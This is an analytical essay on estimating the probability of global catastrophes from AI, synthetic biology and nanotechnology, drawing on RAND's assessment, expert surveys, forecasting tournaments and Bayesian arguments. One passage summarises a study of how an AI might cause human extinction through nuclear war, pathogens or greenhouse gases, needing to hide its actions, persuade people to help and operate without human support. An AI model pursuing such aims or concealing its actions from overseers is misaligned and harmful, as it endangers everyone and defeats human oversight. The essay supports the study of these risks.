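The three components that Avin and colleagues identified describe a disaster once it has begun. For a technology, it helps to include how the disaster begins, which gives a chain of five links. The percentages below are invented. They cover ten years, and each assumes that the earlier links have happened.

1. **Ability (50 per cent).** The technology can do what the scenario requires.
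2. **Access (40 per cent).** People who might misuse it get hold of it, or an organisation puts it somewhere a fault would be dangerous.
3. **Intent or malfunction (20 per cent).** Someone decides to cause mass harm, or the technology goes badly wrong.
4. **Failure of defences (30 per cent).** The people and systems that should stop the harm fail to do so.
5. **Spread to global scale (25 per cent).** The harm reaches several continents and kills millions.

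The probability of the whole chain is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.003

or 0.3 per cent per decade. This is below the 1 per cent minimum for a disaster that kills 10 million people, so the scenario would qualify only if it killed at least 33 million.

Evidence for one link usually does little to support the others. If a new test proved that the technology had the required ability, the first figure would rise from 50 to 100 per cent, but the total would only double, to 0.6 per cent. A dramatic demonstration can therefore change the estimate of overall risk much less than people might expect from the headlines. Anyone arguing for a threat needs some evidence for every link, because a critic can refute the scenario by disproving just one, provided that there is no way around it.

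The multiplication is correct only if each probability takes the earlier links into account. This is easy to get wrong when an analyst collects the figures from different specialists. Suppose the 20 per cent for intent describes groups in general. A group that has gone to the trouble of obtaining a dangerous technology is more likely than most to want to use it, so the right figure might be 40 per cent. Similarly, a disaster is more likely to spread worldwide once defences have failed, perhaps 75 per cent of the time instead of 25. The calculation then becomes

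0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.018

or 1.8 per cent, which is six times the first answer and above the minimum for 10 million deaths. An analyst who treated the links as independent would have wrongly left this threat off the list.

Dependence can also lower the result. If an early demonstration of the technology frightened governments into improving their defences, the chance of those defences failing might drop from 30 to 10 per cent. The result would then fall from the original 0.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

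There are two other reasons to treat such totals with caution. First, errors multiply along with the probabilities. If each of the five figures could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 9.6 per cent, although the extremes would require every error to go the same way. Second, a chain describes only one route to disaster. If ten groups each had a 0.3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be about 3 per cent.

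### RAND's assessment in 2024

The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND to help with the assessment that the 2022 American law required. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six hazards and estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". Willis and colleagues reviewed the published research on each hazard, and the table shows how good they judged the evidence to be.

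| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 m across: every 100 years. About 300 m: every 100,000 years. About 3,000 m: every 10 million years | Geological record of past impacts and observations of nearby objects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
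| Severe climate change | Less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | Robust near-term temperature predictions; more uncertainty in later decades |
| Severe pandemics | No single figure; human behaviour raises the likelihood | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Clear on past eruptions and regional effects; limited on timing, place and global effects |

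The law refers to emerging technologies in general, and Willis and colleagues chose to study AI and synthetic biology, covering synthetic biology under pandemics. Nanotechnology's absence from the table therefore does not mean that RAND considered it harmless.

Willis and colleagues also drew a figure that places scenarios by how far the harm would reach and how good the evidence is. Two of the scenarios with global reach and low-quality evidence are unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a broadly capable AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and intentional pandemics, including those enhanced with synthetic biology. The figure places natural pandemics separately, which makes sense because the historical record covers them but contains very little evidence about engineered ones. They describe the placement as qualitative, so it reflects their judgement rather than measurement.

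For asteroids, by contrast, two independent kinds of evidence support each other. Craters and other geological traces show how often large objects have hit the Earth, while sky surveys show whether any known object is on its way. No comparable survey could find every group that might one day misuse an AI model or a gene synthesiser. Even for asteroids, the evidence is weaker for the later consequences. Willis and colleagues think scientists can confidently predict the immediate physical effects of an impact but not how societies and ecosystems would respond to a very large one.

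Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not centring their assessment on probabilities. First, the evidence is too sparse for many of the hazards. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and mostly ancient, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. They doubted that structured questioning of experts would solve this for very new risks, and said they would have low confidence in a probability from any source. Second, the six risks have such different causes that ranking them by probability times consequence would hide more than it revealed. They instead described how each hazard could lead to harm. This approach, known as a storyline, shows which parts of the causal chain researchers understand and where governments could intervene.

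The first reason is convincing as a warning against precise figures. When estimates of nuclear war range from negligible to over 80 per cent, their average is of little use. But people who draw up a short list have to compare threats, and if they refuse to use numbers, they will still make rough guesses without stating them. A wide range with an explanation seems better than no figure at all.

The lack of evidence also makes RAND's conclusions about AI easy to misread. In 2024, Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity within the next 30 years, and too little evidence to suggest that it would amplify other dangers into a global catastrophe in that time. They had already described the available evidence as scarce, so these findings do not show that such a catastrophe is improbable. They make a similar point themselves, explaining that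 low confidence does not mean low probability. They are not entirely consistent about the trend, because their table of changes over the next decade lists the risk from AI as increasing, while they write in the text beside it that the uncertainties make any change hard to determine.

The state of the evidence did not stay the same for long. In 2025 the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer described a new study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then worked through three ways in which an AI might try to kill everyone:

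- **Nuclear war.** The world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and spread out.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if the AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

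Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. They thought someone could plausibly create such a system, perhaps by accident.

This is a causal model of an unprecedented event, so it supplies some of what was missing in 2024. But the team asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, so they did not estimate the probability of the whole chain of events. They also used a threshold much higher than 10 million deaths, so a scenario they rejected could still be a global catastrophe.

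### How physicists ruled out a burning atmosphere

Edward Teller's wartime worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere is the best-known case of scientists assessing an unprecedented danger. Nobody had yet exploded such a bomb, so there were no past events, precursors or tests to consult. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicists who considered the problem included Hans Bethe, the head of the bomb project's theoretical division. Teller wrote the surviving analysis, LA-602, with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. It dates from August 1946, about a year after the first nuclear test.

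The feared mechanism was simple. An explosion might heat the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei collided and fused. Fusion would release energy, which would heat the next region of air and start the process again. The fire could spread only if each newly heated region met the condition

energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation

The three physicists did not know how often nitrogen nuclei would react at such temperatures, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed a very high rate of reaction and a large release of energy each time, and left out several effects that would cool the air further. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin became worryingly small at the highest temperatures, which only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have produced. In a volume of hot air that large, light would also pick up energy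 from electrons and carry it away, which would stop the reaction.

The exaggeration made the missing data much less important, because a reaction that dies out under assumptions that favour it would also die out under more realistic ones. The physicists had ruled out one step that the scenario required, so they did not need to estimate the others.

They acknowledged that their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility. They also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California, settled the original question more firmly by calculating that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Even if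 seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

The same method can work for an emerging technology wherever known physical laws govern a link. Chemistry and thermodynamics limit what a tiny machine could build, for example, and epidemiologists can model how far a disease with given properties would spread. Intent and the failure of defences depend largely on human choices, so the method cannot settle whether those links hold.

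### What evidence each criterion needs

How strong the evidence should be depends on how it will be used. Navaie argues that a safety claim should need stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie uses this figure only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident record from which to calculate a rate.

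Listing a threat requires less proof than declaring a technology safe, because a mistaken listing mostly wastes attention and money, while a mistaken assurance of safety could lead to many deaths. Still, a scenario should stay off the list if there is no evidence for one of its essential steps, however terrible the outcome would be. Evidence is thin if it covers every step but is scarce, indirect or untested, and reasonable people may draw very different probabilities from it.

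The table lists what would count for and against each of the five criteria under the three readings of "currently qualifies".

| Criterion | Actual harm | Present capacity | Foreseeable capacity | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Records that trace deaths, lost livelihoods or social breakdown to the technology | Tests or sound models in which today's technology could cause such harm | A measured trend or known mechanism that would give it this ability within ten years | A physical limit on the harm, or signs that it would have happened anyway |
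| Scale | At least 10 million excess deaths due to the technology | Evidence for every link in a route to 10 million deaths, despite the defences people really use | Evidence that any missing links will probably be in place within ten years | A necessary link that skilled, well-funded teams repeatedly fail to achieve, or a defence that works in practice |
| Geographical reach | Deaths on several continents | A demonstrated means of spread, such as contagion or widely shared software | A means of spread that works in similar cases | Harm that stays close to where it starts |
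| Probability | A confirmed event, plus reasons to think it could happen again | At least 1 per cent per decade for 10 million deaths, or less for worse outcomes, using only today's technology | The same minimum, after allowing for the chance that the technology never gains the ability | A credible range that lies entirely below the minimum |
| Need for global collaboration | Cases in which countries acting alone failed to protect their people | Evidence that most countries cannot control the source or the spread by themselves | Evidence that people could develop the technology elsewhere if one country restricted it | Measures that most countries could take alone and that would be enough |

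For a risk amplifier, these standards apply only to the added risk. Someone who argues that AI increases the risk from nuclear war needs evidence that AI raises its probability or its death toll. There is already good evidence that nuclear war would be severe, so they do not have to prove that again.

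## Using experts' estimates of probability

AI takeovers and attacks with molecular machines have never happened, so any estimate of their probability depends on judgement rather than a count of past cases. Researchers collect these judgements in several ways. In a survey, each person answers alone and usually only once. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own answers. A forecasting tournament also rewards accuracy, and some of its questions concern events near enough for the forecasts to be checked. Individual experts also state probabilities in lectures, interviews and posts.

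### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI. They emailed people in a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and offered a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited by email or nominated by colleagues, 163 took part, so roughly 110 of the 272 came through professional networks or nominated themselves.

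The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

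The scale covered ten kinds of harm. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The table gives their average answers for some of the highest risks.

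| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Even with pragmatic efforts, environmental harm stayed at 12 per cent and inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent. No risk fell below 5 per cent.

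These percentages cannot be added together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would occur, and some of the risks overlap. An AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows.

The figures are also averages, which a few high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 1 per cent and the tenth says 90 per cent, the average is 9.9 per cent. This matters here because the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

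### How much depends on the $100 billion threshold

A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person alive. It is a hundredth of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion, whereas 1 million deaths is a tenth of their 10 million. The financial and human thresholds are also badly matched to each other, because at the $28 million per life that Pamlin and Armstrong used, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 3,600 deaths.

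Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because estimates of the damage from some risks already exceeded that figure. Even so, one or two experts, commenting anonymously, treated the new threshold as $20 billion a year for five years and argued that the world had already passed it, through cyberattacks that use AI in one comment and AI financial scams in another. A different expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

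The financial threshold probably explains most of the result for scams and unemployment, but less of it for weapons, where deaths in the millions are easier to imagine. Nobody can calculate the exact share because the experts gave one probability covering all ten kinds of harm.

The result is still somewhat relevant to a test based on 10 million deaths. If only a fortieth of the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks represented disasters of that size, their probability would be about 0.5 per cent in five years, or roughly 1 per cent per decade, which is the suggested minimum. But the experts did not estimate the probability of a disaster that large, and a fortieth is only an illustration.

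Saeri and colleagues say their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. However, the Metaculus question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so agreement on it reveals little about the chance of mass death.

### Estimates from 2015 to 2023

In 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong gave synthetic biology and nanotechnology each a 0.01 per cent chance of an infinite impact within a century. For AI they gave a range from 0 to 10 per cent, which came close to admitting that they did not know. If an infinite impact killed everyone now alive, 0.01 per cent per century would mean about 82,000 expected deaths per decade. This is just below the rough minimum of 100,000, so a slightly higher guess would have met it. The 0.01 per cent figures were only placeholders, so they cannot settle whether synthetic biology or nanotechnology belongs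 on a list.

A 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences is often quoted as evidence of alarm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The other 62 per cent gave a lower figure. Respondents had to assume that somebody had developed AI that could outperform humans at every task. A researcher who answered 10 per cent, but saw only an even chance of anyone building such AI, would therefore put the overall chance of disaster from it at 5 per cent.

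The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a more elaborate exercise, in which 169 people made forecasts over four months in 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

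The two groups' estimates remained far apart. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent. The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 12 per cent or more.

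The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, or a tenth of humanity, whereas Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at 1 million. According to Saeri and colleagues, the tournament's estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The difference in thresholds could account for much of the gap between those estimates and their own panel's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. If every tenfold increase in deaths made a disaster five times less likely, raising the threshold from 1 million to 800 million would reduce 21.5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, which is within the tournament's range. If each tenfold increase made it only three times less likely, the result would be 0.9 per cent, and some of the disagreement would remain.

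The gap between the tournament's two groups may also matter less than it seems. Even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction implies about 31 million expected deaths by 2100, or some 4 million per decade, which is forty times the rough minimum of 100,000. But much of that risk may lie beyond the next ten years. The tournament's lowest estimate for 2030 implies almost exactly 100,000 expected deaths per decade, so AI would be a borderline case if judged over a short period.

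### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
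|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts could still be wrong about extinction, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that people will keep it under control. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology, and they were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that superforecasters deserved more trust than AI experts, and this result weakens that argument.

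Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than members of the public but did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Most importantly, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about the risks up to 2100. The best forecasters so far included both people who were worried about the long term and people who were not.

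More discussion does not seem to remove the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from basic differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

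### One expert's judgement

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, leads the Alignment Research Center, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happened on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the American military.

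He said any probability would be somebody's subjective opinion, because there was no quantitative model or set of similar past cases from which to calculate one. He did compare the risk to a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hoped they would not.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had been more specific in September, estimating a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15 per cent chance within three. A steady 4 per cent a year would give only 11.5 per cent over three years, so his figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent in each of the second and third years.

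On a podcast that same November, Christiano suggested a much larger number. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the host's summary that, without a slowdown, there is a 1 in 3 chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. A journalist could therefore accurately attribute 4, 15, 33 or 50 per cent to him that autumn. The figures are compatible, because the 33 per cent is about what AI could do, while the 50 per cent assumes the most reckless path of development. None of them is an estimate of the probability of 10 million deaths. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he gave no probability.

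His statement is useful evidence that a well-informed person is very worried. He may also know of evidence that outsiders cannot see. According to Infobae, he complained that companies hold the key information, and described three researchers from the evaluation group METR who spent weeks examining private data at the AI company Anthropic but could not publish their results. Until somebody publishes such evidence, other people cannot check how much it should change their minds.

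### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who think AI is harmless have little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about its dangers. Suppose one in five invited experts responds and puts a risk at 20 per cent, while the rest would have put it at 2 per cent. The survey average would be 20 per cent, but the average for everyone invited would be 5.6 per cent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually concerned, especially about the risks in their own specialities.

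Earlier surveys show that estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012–14 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, while ordinary technical researchers gave about 7 per cent. In a later survey of people who worked on AI safety and governance, the median was about 10 per cent, but individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

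Many experts also have an interest in the answer. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his estimate alongside the cynical explanation that big AI companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Gizmodo made a similar point about safety organisations, which raise money more easily when the problem seems urgent, but said it would be cynical to consider only that motive. Scher and colleagues, who collected several alarming estimates, were arguing for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

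A company that expects to earn billions from AI also has good reason to play down the danger, and some of the less worried industry leaders want to avoid regulation so that the United States stays ahead. Such interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they do not make an estimate false. Independent experts also disagree. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thought a 10 per cent chance within a decade was not unreasonable, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus saw no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term.

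### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, by calculating from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. The two argue that all three methods fail here. The industrial revolution and animal extinctions are too unlike losing control of a superintelligent machine to give a rate, and no theory of AI resembles the physics that scientists use for asteroids.

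Their argument about track records is more surprising. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a hundredth of events, and by very little on those. Luck in all the other forecasts drowns out the difference. If the lowest figure the cautious forecaster will give is ε, the number of forecasts needed to expose the error is roughly

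1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score

These are two standard ways of scoring forecasts. If ε is 0.01, detecting the error would take about 100 million forecasts under the first and a trillion under the second. A forecaster could therefore spend a whole career rating one-in-a-million dangers at 1 per cent without anyone being able to tell from the results. The logarithmic score may even encourage such overestimates, because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

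Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that governments restricting people's freedom should be able to explain why, and that they cannot do so by citing a probability with no method behind it. They think governments can still use forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, and should choose policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

The usual reply, which applies to RAND's caution about probabilities as well, is that every decision implies one. Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If *p* is the chance of the disaster, the measure is worth its cost when

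0.5 × *p* × $10 trillion > $10 billion

or when *p* is above 0.2 per cent. A government that rejects the measure because it costs too much is acting as if the chance were lower than that, whether or not anybody has said so. A reader who commented on the essay added that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

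The reply is convincing, but it does not show that a survey average is a good guide. In the example above, a government only needs to know whether *p* is likely to be above 0.2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also strongest for extinction, because there can be no record of past human extinctions. It is weaker for smaller disasters. Cybercrime, for example, already has a record of losses that forecasters can extend.

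### Rules for using experts' estimates

Anyone who quotes experts' central estimate should also report the spread. "AI experts say 3 per cent", for example, leaves out how much the experts in the tournament disagreed. Their disagreement affects the decision only if their estimates fall on both sides of the minimum probability, in which case other evidence has to settle the question.

The estimate should also cover the same harm, period and conditions as the threshold in use. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* finds Toby Ord's 16 per cent estimate 16 times higher than the superforecasters' total for extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which is a broader category. Similarly, a 10 per cent chance of a $100 billion loss should never be presented as a 10 per cent chance of mass death.

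A forecaster's track record is worth checking, but it is evidence only about the part of the problem it covers. Some forecasts of AI's abilities can now be checked quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey of predictions for 2025 with what happened. Success in such forecasts is a reason to trust someone's views on ability, the first step towards a catastrophe, but does not test their views on intent, defences or global spread. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the domain experts gave a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

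## What it shows that no catastrophe has happened yet

Nobody has traced 10 million deaths to AI, synthetic biology or nanotechnology, and sceptics find this reassuring. Strictly speaking, absence of evidence is evidence of absence, although people who worry about these technologies often reply that it isn't. If the sound of a burglar alarm makes a break-in more probable, its silence must make one less probable, though perhaps only slightly. How much less depends on how reliably burglars set it off.

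Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a number on this:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50 per cent probability means odds of 1 and a 20 per cent probability means odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the observation is that nothing has happened,

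likelihood ratio = P(nothing seen if the threat is real) ÷ P(nothing seen if it is not)

The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against a threat only to the extent that the threat, if real, would probably have caused one by now. When a catastrophe would be unlikely this early even if the threat were real, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the absence of one barely changes the probability that the threat is real.

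Suppose a precursor had an 80 per cent chance of appearing by now if a threat is real and a 20 per cent chance if it is not, and that a search would certainly have found it if it had appeared. If the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 80, or a quarter, so someone who initially gave the threat a 50 per cent chance of being real should lower that to 20 per cent. If the search finds the precursor, they should raise it to 80 per cent.

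Finding nothing is much weaker evidence when the search is poor. If the searchers would have noticed the precursor only half the time, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 40 per cent. If they would have noticed it one time in ten, the probability falls only to 48 per cent. Anyone who says there have been no warning signs should therefore also say who looked for them and how well.

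Some researchers argue from missing evidence even when they were unlikely to find any. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* gives a case from the geology of the distant past and suggests that such arguments are justified because they help scientists investigate related assumptions. This is sensible advice about research, since asking why nothing turned up may reveal that nobody looked in the right place, but it does not make the absence any stronger as evidence.

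### What the quiet years can rule out

The simplest way to use a clean record is to assume a constant annual probability *p* again, so that the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest value of *p* that fits the record is the one that would have given those quiet years only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

People have used language models widely for about four years, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Four quiet years give an upper bound of about 53 per cent a year. Scientists have been able to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, for about 53 years, and that record gives an upper bound of about 5.5 per cent. (It assumes that COVID-19 did not come from genetic engineering, which a few scientists still dispute.)

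Doctors use a quicker version of this formula for complications that have not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper bound as roughly 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. The shortcut gives 5.7 per cent for 53 years, which is close enough, but its 75 per cent for four years is too high, so a short record needs the exact formula.

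An upper bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. The same calculation would give 53 per cent for a board game that went on sale in 2022, because four years is too short a record to exclude even a very high risk. Showing that a threat fell below the rough minimum of 1 per cent per decade would take nearly 3,000 years without a catastrophe. No emerging technology can have such a record, so the absence of past catastrophes alone can never justify leaving one off the list.

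Any estimate has to start from some view of how likely the event was before the record began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a new dye for medical scans. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the shortcut gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. But doctors know the old dye causes serious reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients. An analyst who starts from that figure, with a reasonable allowance for doubt, gets an upper bound of 0.11 per cent and an average estimate of 0.022 per cent.

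Emerging technologies seldom have an older equivalent to compare them with. Statisticians have several standard starting assumptions for someone who knows nothing, and Winkler and colleagues found that these give very different estimates when nothing has happened yet, especially over a short record. After four years without a catastrophe, one common choice puts the chance of one in the fifth year at 17 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, whatever the technology.

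It is more useful to compare two definite hypotheses, such as that a technology carries a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe and that it carries none. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96 per cent under the first hypothesis and 100 per cent under the second, so someone who initially considered them equally likely should lower the probability of the first from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk, starting from 50 per cent each time.

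| Annual risk under the hypothesis | Its probability after 4 quiet years | Its probability after 53 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 49% | 37% |
| 0.1% (about 1% per decade) | 49.9% | 48.7% |

The years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against predictions of an almost immediate disaster, but very weak evidence against a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which is still large enough to qualify.

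### When the risk changes from year to year

If a risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and doubles annually as a technology's abilities grow, the first four years have a 98.5 per cent chance of passing without a catastrophe, yet by the eighth year the annual risk is 12.8 per cent. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) point out in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that when a risk changes over time, a record without catastrophes limits only the average risk over the whole period, not the risk in the latest year.

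A record without catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety when use of the technology is growing. If every use carries the same tiny risk, the number of uses measures experience better than the number of years. When use doubles every year, next year's use will exceed that of all previous years combined, however long the record.

A period without catastrophe shows how the technology and its safeguards performed together. That record stops being a good guide to the danger if someone removes the safeguards or attackers learn to get around them. If defences are improving, the record may exaggerate the danger.

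A count of catastrophes also leaves out near misses. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) refers to seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space hit the Earth's atmosphere or surface and prompted some military reaction. In such an incident, officers might mistake the explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. A count of nuclear wars in those years would be zero, with no trace of these near misses.

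### What humanity's survival does and does not show

Extinction is the catastrophe that humanity has avoided for the longest time. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude from this that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They warn that nobody can give a similar guarantee for dangers that our ancestors did not face, such as biological warfare.

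Baum thinks people read too much into this record even for natural hazards. The paper starts with a formula for estimating the probability of a failure that has never occurred:

P = 1/(3n)

For 200,000 years of survival, the formula gives an annual extinction probability of about 1 in 600,000. For nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old when Baum wrote, it gives about 1 in 230. Several researchers have used this reasoning to argue that human-made risks are far greater than natural ones. They may well be right, but the 1 in 230 mainly reflects how recently people invented the bomb. The formula would give the same figure for any harmless invention from 1945.

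Baum's main objection is that the formula assumes a constant risk. Asteroids and volcanoes have probably changed little over 200,000 years, but human society has changed enormously. The solar storm that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have done practically no harm to Stone Age hunters, but one of the same size today could damage power grids and cost trillions of dollars. A deadly disease in prehistory might have wiped out one isolated group and left no trace for archaeologists, but today it could spread around the world by plane.

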